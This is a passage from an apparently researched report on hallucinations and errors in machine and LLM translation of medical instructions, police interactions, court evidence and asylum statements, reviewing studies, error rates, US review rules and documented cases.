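In human review, a qualified translator compares the output with the source and corrects it before use. The museum experiment offers some support for this approach, because the 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error and chose the right picture about as often when the translation was misleading as when it was not. Vasileva and Sim also relied on human translators to confirm additions that their company's quality software had missed.

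Reviewers still make mistakes, and professionals often disagree about what counts as an addition. Almaghout and colleagues measured that disagreement. They caution against replacing people with LLMs, even where an LLM agrees with people more than people agree with one another, because the human judgements are unreliable. They recommend using people and LLMs together.

Review is also slow. The translators in the believability study averaged two minutes per segment. At that pace, the hospital in the earlier example would need about 3,300 hours a year to review its 100,000 sentences, roughly two full-time jobs. This would cost about $133,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. Ordinary review might well be faster, since these translators gave three ratings per segment and were not paid by the number they finished.

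Reviewers who work faster risk missing hallucinations. If one sentence in 3,000 contains a hallucination, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each sentence would find about one every 100 hours. After days of accurate text, the reviewer could easily start skimming, or read only the translation and check the source when something sounds odd. A reviewer working this way would catch clumsy wording but miss a fluent hallucination such as "for seven days". It is uncertain how many hallucinations tired or hurried reviewers miss.

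Reviewers can save time by checking only the riskiest translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a test on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Software translated them back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording was lost. Reviewing the 20% ranked worst would have caught 67.1% of the major errors and missed about 68. The sample contained more errors than usual, so the ranking might work less well on ordinary text.

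Finding reviewers can be harder than paying them. The international standard for product instructions recommends reviewers who are native speakers of the target language, fluent in the source language and familiar with the product. Oksanen points out that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 such reviewers, and that manufacturers rarely have one for every language. A hospital also needs reviewers who understand medicine.

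Bilingual experts are scarcest for low-resource languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), a study of eight languages, cites their scarcity as a reason to use automatic scores, but these scores are also least reliable for low-resource languages.

### When the alternative is no translation

The main argument against strict review is that it may leave people without a translation. A clinic that can't find a Haitian Creole reviewer might hand the patient a letter in English. Martindale and Carpuat note that people who distrust machine translation may choose not to communicate at all. A written translation can be useful even after an interpreter has explained everything, because patients forget what they hear.

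This argument is strong for widely used languages. At the average rate for the older LLMs, about one 20-sentence letter in 150 would contain a hallucination. Withholding all 150 would protect at most one patient from an invented statement and leave the other 149 without written instructions they could read. Ordinary translation errors add to the risk, but for routine advice a translation is probably better than none.

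The case for giving patients a machine translation is much weaker for languages that no system handles well. Human raters found critical errors in at least 38% of Gemini's translations from Dinka into English, and translation into Dinka is probably worse. At that rate, a 20-sentence letter would have critical errors in about eight sentences. The patient might be better off with the English letter and a relative who can read it.

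The argument also holds only if no interpreter, approved leaflet or bilingual colleague is available, so the clinic should check for these first. If it does send an unreviewed translation, it can print the English alongside so that a bilingual relative or pharmacist could compare the two, even if the patient can't.

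## What is known about harm in healthcare?

Machine translation of medical instructions often produces errors that could harm a patient, especially in languages such as Somali and Armenian. Nobody knows how often these errors cause actual harm, because the clinical studies had people rate the translations and did not follow patients. Most also scored invented content together with other kinds of error, so they provide little direct evidence about hallucination.

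About 28.5 million US residents have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Most of them probably get no written translation. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

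### How a wrong instruction can injure

Patients follow discharge instructions at home, where no clinician is watching. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields et al., 2025) gives examples of harmful errors from a study at Seattle Children's Hospital. The translation of an asthma plan left out the instruction on which medicines to give when the child felt unwell. Another text said to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding. The translation called it a "test tube". A parent who didn't understand the instruction could send food into the child's lungs.

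Translation errors in warning signs can delay care. In a list of reasons to call a cardiologist after a catheter procedure, the translation of "limping" was unintelligible, so a parent might not have known to call if their child was limping.

None of these examples is clearly a hallucination, but an invented instruction could cause the same injuries. For example, a translation that added the word "twice" could double a dose.

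A bad translation of a consent form can take away a patient's choice even if the treatment goes well. For example, if a form says that the surgeon will remove an ovary only if it is diseased, and the translation omits "only if it is diseased", the patient would be agreeing to have the ovary removed even if it is healthy. None of the studies below tested consent forms.

Translation errors can also mislead a doctor who is taking a patient's history. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded a relative in a Taiwanese clinic explaining that a patient's kidney function was very poor and that he couldn't have any more injections. In Google Translate's Japanese version, his fingers and his "kidney's index finger" were in a bad state. A doctor relying on it might not have learned why the family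 objected to more injections.

### A blinded comparison with professional translators

The most thorough comparison with human translators tested an NMT system, not an LLM. Martos and colleagues chose Microsoft's Azure AI Translator over an LLM, partly because hospital staff preferred its output in a small trial. The hospital's informatics leaders also strongly preferred it because they worried an LLM would hallucinate.

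Guerreiro and colleagues' 2023 study, one of the four references given for that worry, found that dedicated neural machine translation (NMT) systems also often hallucinated in low-resource languages. Choosing an NMT system therefore did not remove the risk.

The study worked like this:

1. The researchers took 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had issued in 2023 and 2024, and divided them into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.
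2. Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated all the sections into Simplified Chinese, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese.
3. Other professional translators compared each section with the English, without knowing who or what had translated it. They scored fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers called an error "clinically impactful" if its severity score was 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care) or 3 (delays care). Pediatricians decided the cases where the translators were unsure.

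The table shows the share of sections, and of whole instructions, with at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |

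The Somali result is bad enough that a hospital should not send such translations without review. The category covering 92% of the sections includes errors that would only delay care, so those sections would not necessarily all injure someone. The average severity score for the Somali machine translations was 2.43, between impairing and delaying care.

The professional translators made impactful errors too, in more than half of the Chinese instructions, and any fair judgement of machine translation has to allow for this. In Spanish, the system and the professionals did equally well when compared section by section. The system had errors in twice as many whole instructions (8 against 4), but with only 34 instructions this difference could easily be chance.

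The raters in the study may have recognised machine translations by their style, and only one person scored each section. Different people rated each language, so the Chinese raters may have been stricter than the Spanish ones. The comparison between machine and professional translation within each language is more reliable, because the same person scored both versions of a section.

Martos and colleagues did not count fabrications separately, but a rough calculation suggests that there were few in the Chinese translations. The 148 sections probably contained 500 or 600 sentences. LLMs hallucinate in about 1 in 3,000 sentences in widely used languages, so we would expect about 0.2 hallucinations, yet 77 sections had clinically impactful errors. Even if Azure AI Translator's rate were several times higher, ordinary errors would still have caused most of the risk. This reasoning is much weaker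 for Somali, because hallucination is more common in low-resource languages.

Extra training on the hospital's own documents improved the system's output only in Vietnamese, so the researchers used the standard version for Spanish and Chinese. Microsoft did not offer such training for Somali, where improvement was most needed.

### How LLMs compare

An early study by Brewster and colleagues in 2024 compared ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional translators on 20 standardized pediatric instructions, according to *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024). Both tools were rated similarly to the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. Later results followed this pattern.

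LLMs have continued to do well in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real emergency department instructions. Two physicians and two medical interpreters gave average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5 on every measure. One reviewer flagged one translation for using *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team later accepted this as a normal Spanish term. The study had no human translation for comparison, but the scores were close to the maximum.

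Results in other languages are more mixed. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 short free-text instructions from a children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated GPT-4o's translations and professional translations without knowing which were which.

The next table shows these results beside those of Martos and colleagues. Each pair of numbers gives the machine's score out of 5, then the professionals'. The NMT column shows scores for error severity and the LLM column shows scores for overall quality, so scores can be compared only within a cell.

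| Language | NMT (Azure AI Translator) | LLM (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.66 and 4.69 | Similar to professionals |
| Bengali | Not tested | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.45 and 4.35 | Generally worse than professionals |
| Arabic | Not tested | Generally worse than professionals |
| Vietnamese | 3.59 and 4.42 | Not tested |
| Armenian | Not tested | 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Somali | 2.43 and 4.47 | Worse than professionals on every measure |

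The two kinds of system have similar strengths and weaknesses here. Bengali is the main surprise, since researchers often treat it as underrepresented online. A language's reputation may therefore not be a reliable guide to how well a system will handle it.

Studies that tested LLMs and conventional machine translation on the same text slightly favor LLMs. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found ChatGPT-4 generally more accurate than Google Translate on patient-specific instructions, especially in Chinese and Russian. They put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. Wu, Mackey and colleagues had translators check versions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The translators found five potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot and none from ChatGPT-4. Many involved medical abbreviations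 that the tool had mistranslated or left unexplained. Copilot is also an LLM product, so this result only partly favors LLMs.

Overall accuracy, then, gives hospitals little reason to avoid LLMs. It is still uncertain whether LLMs produce more of the fluent but invented text that the Seattle staff worried about.

Newer LLMs may also have narrowed the gap between languages, but the evidence is weak. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 medical documents in eight languages. The models back-translated the output, and the researchers used LaBSE to measure how similar the result was to the original English. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954.

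No human checked the translations, and both LaBSE and back-translation can miss small errors. A second automatic score, COMET, compared the output directly with professional translations and was significantly lower for Haitian Creole and Tagalog than for the widely used languages. The documents were mostly formal leaflets on cancer and vaccines, which are an easier test than a doctor's hurried note to one patient. Professional translations of the documents already existed, so some of those translations may have been in the models' training data.

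A small check at a Seattle hospital was less encouraging. Jue (2026), an emergency physician, had the hospital's translators examine output from ChatGPT and Google Translate without seeing the original English. Both tools had produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Jue gives no error counts. A made-up word differs from an invented instruction, but a patient can't safely follow either.

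### Why inventions go uncounted

The usual rating form makes additions easy to overlook. Raters score adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity, and Wu, Mackey and colleagues define adequacy as roughly how much of the original information the translation conveys. A fluent translation with an added "for seven days" still conveys all of the original information, so it could score 5 on both adequacy and fluency. A careful rater would lower the scores for meaning and severity, but the published averages would not show that invented text was the cause.

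Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, had a small LLM translate 200 Korean psychiatric notes into English. They classified additions separately from misinterpretations and omissions, but their figure of 2.12 errors per 250 words combines all three. They judged that none of the errors would have changed a diagnosis.

Their paper also reports hallucination rates of 30.2% and 13.4%, but these are for the diagnostic clues that the model drew from the Korean notes and from the English translations, not for the translations themselves.

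*The quality and safety of using generative AI* provides the closest thing to a count of hallucinations in clinical translation, although it tested a different task. GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 discharge summaries as instructions for patients. It hallucinated in 6% of them, and 3% contained new medications. Rewriting gives a model more freedom than translating does, and GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these figures can't be used as a hallucination rate for translation. But they show that counting hallucinations in a clinical study is practical.

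Counting only hallucinations would miss some errors that look like inventions to the reader. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, tested the translation service DeepL on 310 German radiology reports. One report contained the word "Mehrsklerosierung" (increased hardening of tissue, usually bone), which DeepL translated as "multiple sclerosis". This is an ordinary mistranslation, because it can be traced to the German word, but the patient would read that they have a serious disease that no radiologist had diagnosed.

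The same study raises doubts about rating scales. Eight radiologists scored 30 of the reports from 1 to 5 and agreed about as often as they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.078). They agreed much more on which words to correct, but partly because they all started from the same DeepL text and left most of it unchanged. Raters in the GPT-4o study agreed more, but only moderately in five of the six languages. Small differences between average scores therefore mean little. It would probably be more informative to publish corrections and label each one as an addition, an omission or a mistranslation.

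Seibold and colleagues also tested whether standard automatic scores and two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, could pick out the reports that needed review. None did significantly better than guessing, though 30 reports is a small sample.

Small samples also make reassuring results less reassuring than they look. If a study finds no harmful errors in n translations, and errors occur independently, the highest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with this (at 95% confidence) is:

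highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Wu, Mackey and colleagues examined only 12 translations by ChatGPT-4, so its true rate of harmful errors could be as high as 22%. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, found that GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek never confused the left and right breast in 15 translations, but the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. For the 100 Spanish instructions translated by Claude, the upper limit is about 3%. At that rate, a hospital that sends out 5,000 translated letters a year could send up to 150 harmful ones.

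### Spoken conversations

Tools that interpret speech usually have to transcribe it before translating it. If the speech recognition software adds a sentence that the patient never said, even a faithful translation of the transcript will include it. Comparing the translation with the transcript would not reveal the error, so somebody would have to listen to the recording.

Chao and colleagues ran the most realistic test of medical conversation, using 20 heart and lung consultations with 2,450 utterances. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 of the utterances on a scale of 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app.

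The test somewhat favored GPT-4o, whose instructions identified each speaker and the type of clinic, while Google Translate received only the transcripts. The researchers also excluded exchanges that all three tools had translated identically, which removed many of the easy ones.

GPT-4o translated the relative's remark about kidney function correctly, but it also seems to have added a detail. Its Japanese says that someone had *told* the family that further injections were out of the question, which the Chinese sentence doesn't mention. Chao and colleagues present the translation as correct and do not comment on the addition, which might have had some support earlier in the conversation. If it didn't, the translation turned a relative's opinion into a report of medical advice, which a doctor might give more weight.

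The study mostly avoided speech recognition errors because GPT-4o and Google Translate worked from verbatim transcripts, and a research assistant read those transcripts aloud for UD Talk. In a real clinic, people interrupt each other, cough and pause.

Pauses are a known problem for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In a study by Koenecke and colleagues, summarized by Healthcare Brew (2024), Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 187 of 13,140 ten-second audio segments (1.4%). Silence at the beginning or end of a recording seemed to trigger the errors. Four competing systems, from Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and RevAI, produced none. A hospital can therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing different software.

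At the same rate of invention, a ten-minute consultation would have about a 58% chance of containing at least one. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary speech, because the recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Their speech contains more long pauses. The estimate is still relevant to healthcare because stroke patients also need interpreters.

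In an example printed by Koenecke (2024), a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. Nearly 40% of the inventions could have led to misunderstanding or misrepresentation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Whisper invents parts of transcriptions — a lot*. Fortune (2024) reports that Whisper also made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

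At the time, over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper for decisions where accuracy is important. This evidence comes from transcription within one language, using models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often current interpreting tools invent speech.

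### Documented harm and potential harm

There is good evidence that language barriers harm patients. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* cites research linking limited English to more medication errors and unplanned return visits to emergency departments. These harms come from poor communication in general, including English instructions that patients couldn't read. They are a reason to provide translations, but they don't show that machine translations are dangerous.

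The studies of machine translation itself assess potential harm. A rater judges that the mistranslation "test tube" could injure a child, but nobody checks whether a family received the sentence, believed it and acted on it. Some families would notice the mistake, call the hospital or remember what a nurse had shown them. None of these studies traces an actual injury to a hallucination or an ordinary error in a machine translation.

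A lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence of safety. To connect an injury with a hallucination, a hospital would have to know that someone had used a translation tool, keep a copy of the output and have a bilingual person compare it with the original. Clinicians often use public tools such as Google Translate informally, without leaving a record. If a translation invented a seven-day limit and a patient stopped taking tablets because of it, the hospital would probably record that the patient had not followed instructions.

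A more direct test would compare medication errors and return visits among patients who received reviewed translations, unreviewed translations, or only an interpreter's explanation. Giving patients unreviewed translations would be hard to justify, even in a trial, in languages where machine translation performs as badly as it did in Somali.

### The US rule on human review

US law requires human review of many medical translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination in health programs and covers almost every hospital. It applies to insurance marketplaces, federally run health programs and organizations that receive federal funds (National Health Law Program, 2024).

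The regulation appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules. A provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any one of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
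- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A discharge letter with medicines and warning signs would almost always qualify for review, but an appointment reminder might not. In a law firm's analysis, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) notes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considered requiring review of every machine translation and decided against it. In December 2024, HHS added that in an emergency the review can wait until it is practicable, and that patients should be warned that the text may contain errors.

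HHS based the rule on older evidence. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department as saying, when the rule was still a proposal, that every study had found unacceptably high error rates. This is no longer true of Spanish, for which recent systems have matched professional translators on several measures, but it is still true of Somali. The rule does not distinguish between languages, so it is simple to apply but requires the same review for the safest translations as for the worst.

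The review requirement was still in the regulations on July 20, 2026, but federal support for language access has weakened. *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary from the immigrants' rights group NILC, argues that new Justice Department guidance did not remove the underlying civil rights law. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 HHS rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, an older civil rights law. A policy has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a group, even if nobody intended it to.

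Section 1557's requirement to review machine translations is a separate provision, so it does not depend on proving disparate impact. But a hospital that sends out bad Somali translations is rarely trying to discriminate, so the change probably removes one way to challenge those translations.

Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen reports that Texas requires providers to disclose their use of AI in health services, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A disclaimer may prompt a patient to ask questions, but it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. A California bill that would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of a translation was still pending in May 2026.

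There is some evidence that review works. In the 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, professional linguists took an average of 7.1 minutes to correct GPT-4o's translations of instructions averaging 75 words, and 16.8 minutes to translate from scratch. Raters scored the corrected versions at least as highly as the professional translations in most languages. At the same pace, a letter of 243 words, the median length in the Seattle study, would take about 23 minutes to correct and 55 minutes to translate from scratch.

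However, quick reviews may not always be good ones. GPT-4o was weak in both Armenian and Somali, but the linguists spent 11.2 minutes on each Armenian text and only 3.9 on each Somali one. The corrected Armenian translations scored higher overall than the professional ones, while the corrected Somali translations scored lower for adequacy and fluency. The Somali scores may have been lower because the reviewers left too many errors uncorrected.

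The rule also limits what a hospital can do when no translator is available. It can't require patients to bring their own interpreter, and it can rely on an adult relative only in an emergency or if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present. Giving patients a letter in English and hoping a relative will explain it is therefore a poor substitute for language assistance, even if the relative's English is excellent.

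A more practical option, which Jue recommends, is to go through the instructions with a qualified phone or video interpreter while the patient is present. The patient can ask questions right away, and most US hospitals already have access to phone interpreters. However, the patient still has no reliable written copy to check at home.

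## What is known about harm in police, court and asylum work?

Machine translation errors have led to a mistaken arrest in the West Bank, caused US prosecutors to lose their evidence in a drug case and, according to translators, contributed to refused asylum claims. The errors with a traceable cause appear to be ordinary translation errors, mostly from systems older than today's LLMs. The clearest case of an LLM adding text to legal evidence comes from a British asylum appeal in 2026. The added sentence was so obviously out of place that it did no apparent harm.

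### How an invented date becomes a contradiction

Judges and asylum officers often can't read the original text, so the translation becomes the evidence. Capus, Griebel and Havelka, in a book on intercepted phone calls, point out that courts may convict people based on conversations in a language that neither the judges nor the police understand. Human translators handle those calls, but a court would be no more able to notice something a machine had added.

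Asylum cases are especially exposed. There is often little evidence besides the applicant's own account, and officers test that account by looking for contradictions. In this constructed example, an Afghan woman writes a statement in Pashto and her lawyer's office translates it with an LLM:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Her statement | The men came to our house after evening prayers and beat my brother. We fled a week later. |
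| English translation | On March 14, the men came to our house after evening prayers and beat my brother. We fled a week later. |
| Her answer at the interview | It was in May. We left a week after that. |

The officer now has two dates, two months apart. If a border stamp shows that she left in late May, "a week later" looks false too, although everything she wrote is true. Her only honest explanation is that she never gave a date, which sounds like an excuse because she signed the English statement.

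Asylum statements normally contain dates, so nobody has an obvious reason to check this one against the Pashto.

Longer statements are more likely to contain such a contradiction, because one invented detail is enough to create it. Older LLMs hallucinated at a rate of about 1 in 3,000 in widely used languages. At that rate, a 100-sentence statement would have about a 3% chance of containing a hallucination. The chance would be about 63% at the rate of roughly 1% found for Pashto and Swahili with the large M2M-100 model, though that model is from an earlier generation.

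An appeal to the UK's Upper Tribunal, numbered UI-2025-003090, shows the same process with a human interpreter. The interview transcript recorded the applicant as naming the "Ministry of Information", which he denied saying. It also recorded him as mentioning the "Ministry of International Security", which he said came from the interpreter. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, used the transcript to argue that he had contradicted his witness statement, and the first judge relied on that argument in finding against him. He later argued that a certified translation proved the mistake.

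Deadlines make such mistakes harder to correct. In the United States, people must normally apply for asylum within a year of arriving, so an invented arrival date could make a valid application look late. Limited time also makes translations harder to check. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, describes lawyers whose translation app kept breaking down. They ran out of time and missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse.

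### A greeting and a request to search a car

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption wishing people good morning. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police concluded that he was planning an attack and arrested him, as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*.

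Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) quotes a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the Facebook post before the arrest. Police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation that August, so the software was probably an NMT system. The mistranslation was almost certainly an ordinary error rather than a hallucination, since all the proposed explanations start from the word the man actually wrote. Readers of Language Log, a linguistics blog, found a rare dictionary sense of the Arabic word that means "to attack by morning". Others pointed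 out that changing one letter gives "he will slaughter them" and that dropping one gives a word that can mean "hurt". Nobody confirmed which explanation was right.

The best-documented police case is *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, which a federal court in Kansas decided in June 2018. In September 2017, a state trooper stopped a Spanish-speaking driver and typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop for the driver to read. According to the trooper, he asked, "Can I search the car?" The driver seemed to agree, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

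Google Translate rendered that question in Spanish as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and when somebody put the Spanish back into Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" The system made an ordinary error by choosing the wrong sense of "search", and back-translation would have exposed it at the roadside.

Under US law, the government has to prove that consent to a search was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court found that it had not done so. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when the driver said he didn't understand. Nobody had saved the trooper's questions or Google's translations, so the court couldn't tell what the driver was answering when he said "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes."

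The government then argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith, and that someone who doesn't speak Spanish can't check a live interpreter's translation either. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the trooper had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. It excluded the drugs from evidence.

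Other courts have reached different results with similar wording. In *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case, an officer also used "Puedo buscar", and the court accepted the search. But that officer had first asked in English while pointing, and the defendant had responded by opening the trunk.

Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* describes a third case, involving a suspect named Ramirez-Mendoza, in which Google Translate rendered "search" as *registrar*. This is the normal Spanish verb for a police search, so the translation of that word was better than the one in Kansas. The court still rejected the consent, partly because the government had offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search".

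In these cases, uncertainty about the translation helped the person who received it, because the government had to prove consent. But asylum seekers have to establish their own claims, so a doubtful translation usually counts against them.

In November 2026, police in Bhopal, India, used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian woman's account of rape and confinement into Hindi, then arrested two people, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026). Nobody has reported an error in the translation or an independent check of it.

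Her language was probably Swahili. In the 2026 crisis test, at least one commercial system translated Swahili usably to and from English, but the test did not cover Swahili into Hindi. Using ChatGPT may well have been better than leaving her unable to report the crime. However, if her testimony through a human interpreter later differs from the recorded complaint, the defense could use the difference against her. Somebody should therefore check the translation against her original words before the trial.

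### Reported errors in asylum applications

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a case similar to the constructed one above. A US court rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's asylum claim because she had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, while her written application seemed to say that other people were with her. In 2020, the translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

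The article doesn't name the tool, but given the date, it was almost certainly not an LLM like those in use today. This was again an ordinary error, because the tool mistranslated a pronoun that was in the source. But "we" falsely implied that she had companions, as effectively as a fabricated sentence would have.

The Star reports on a Brazilian man, given the pseudonym Carlos, who could not read or write and spent six months in US immigration detention. He filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet connected to a translation app. His translator later found wrong names for his city and state, and reversed sentences. She believes these errors are why his first attempts to get released were rejected, though this is not a court's finding. Speech recognition may have caused some of the errors.

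The same article mentions names translated as months. The cause can't be confirmed without the originals, but some Afghan names may have been mistranslated because they are also the names of months. Asad, for example, is a common man's name and a month in the Afghan calendar. An ordinary error could therefore turn "Asad came to the house" into a sentence about August, and an asylum officer would see a date the applicant never gave.

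Futurism, citing the Guardian, describes another case in which a translation called someone in a woman's application her "boss", and the government denied the application. This also looks like a mistranslated word rather than invented text.

These accounts are credible but not independent of one another, because most come from Respond Crisis Translation, a group that provides human translators to migrants. People come to the group for help with bad translations, so its cases can't show how common such errors are. It also has an interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the cases wrong. None of the accounts includes a court record that would let an outsider compare the original with the translation.

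According to The Star, one of the group's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, who is on the group's Afghan team, says he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect if people relied on machines. The first figure is an estimate about past cases and the second is a prediction, so neither measures how often machine translation makes errors or hallucinates.

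### A chatbot's sentence in a witness letter

A UK asylum tribunal decided the LLM case, *AA v SOSHD*, on October 5, 2026. A witness had written a letter in Arabic saying that he knew the applicant from political activity in Egypt. The English version ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or to use more neutral wording. Lee (2026), a barrister, quotes the judge's account of what happened next.

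The judge suspected that AI had drafted the letter and asked the witness about it. The witness replied that he had written it himself, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. If his account is true, ChatGPT added the last sentence during translation, and the addition was harmless because no witness would write such a sentence.

But in her comparison, the daughter missed the sentence in which the chatbot offered its services, and so did the solicitors who filed the letter. Reviewers who can miss that sentence would probably also miss an added date.

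The Home Office's representative argued that the witness's evidence went further than the applicant's own account of his political involvement, but he did not argue that the use of ChatGPT made the letter less reliable. Nobody suggested that the translation had caused the mismatch. Still, a small embellishment in translation would produce this kind of mismatch, and the tribunal could have ruled it out only by having someone compare the letter with the Arabic.

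Once a translation error is in the record, other software can repeat it. The Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarize asylum interview transcripts, and made the tool available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns against such tools, also found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The 9% figure covers errors in summarizing, not translation. But even an accurate summary would repeat a date invented in translation, and a caseworker reading it would be further from the applicant's words.

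### How well do LLMs translate legal text?

The most favorable evidence comes from Switzerland, which has four official languages. Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 180,000 matched passages from laws, summaries of court decisions and press releases for *SwiLTra-Bench*. The strongest general-purpose LLMs of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated all three kinds of document well and did best overall. Dedicated translation systems translated laws well but did worse on the summaries of decisions. Extra training improved small open models considerably, but they still did worse than the leading LLMs.

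Results from Hong Kong are less encouraging. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of translating court judgments there, found that LLMs had substantial limitations because they knew too little about the local legal system. Models built for law did not always beat general ones. The researchers got better results by giving several LLMs separate jobs, such as checking the meaning, the legal terms and the citations. Removing any of these three checks clearly lowered quality. Two or three rounds of revision were usually enough.

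There is some evidence of more serious problems in Arabic. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), guidance from the US National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises courts, cites a study of ChatGPT's translations of legal documents. The study found that the translations used imprecise terms and handled long sentences badly, which left it unclear who was responsible for what.

Using a second LLM to check legal translations can also give false reassurance. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) used machine translations of 199 questions from Bangladesh's bar exams. To test two LLM judges, the researchers planted 16 obvious errors by swapping answer options. The weaker judge caught only 3. The stronger one flagged 29 unaltered translations, though some may have contained real errors.

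None of these studies reports how often an LLM invented content, and none tested asylum statements. Swiss laws and Hong Kong judgments are formal, carefully edited texts. An asylum statement may be a handwritten account by a frightened person, in a language with far less training text, so the good Swiss results are probably a poor guide to it. The limited evidence on police interviews points to worse results. Multilingual Connections, a translation company, told The Star in 2023 that much of the output was nonsense when it machine-translated extracts from such interviews.

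### Why courts and police use it

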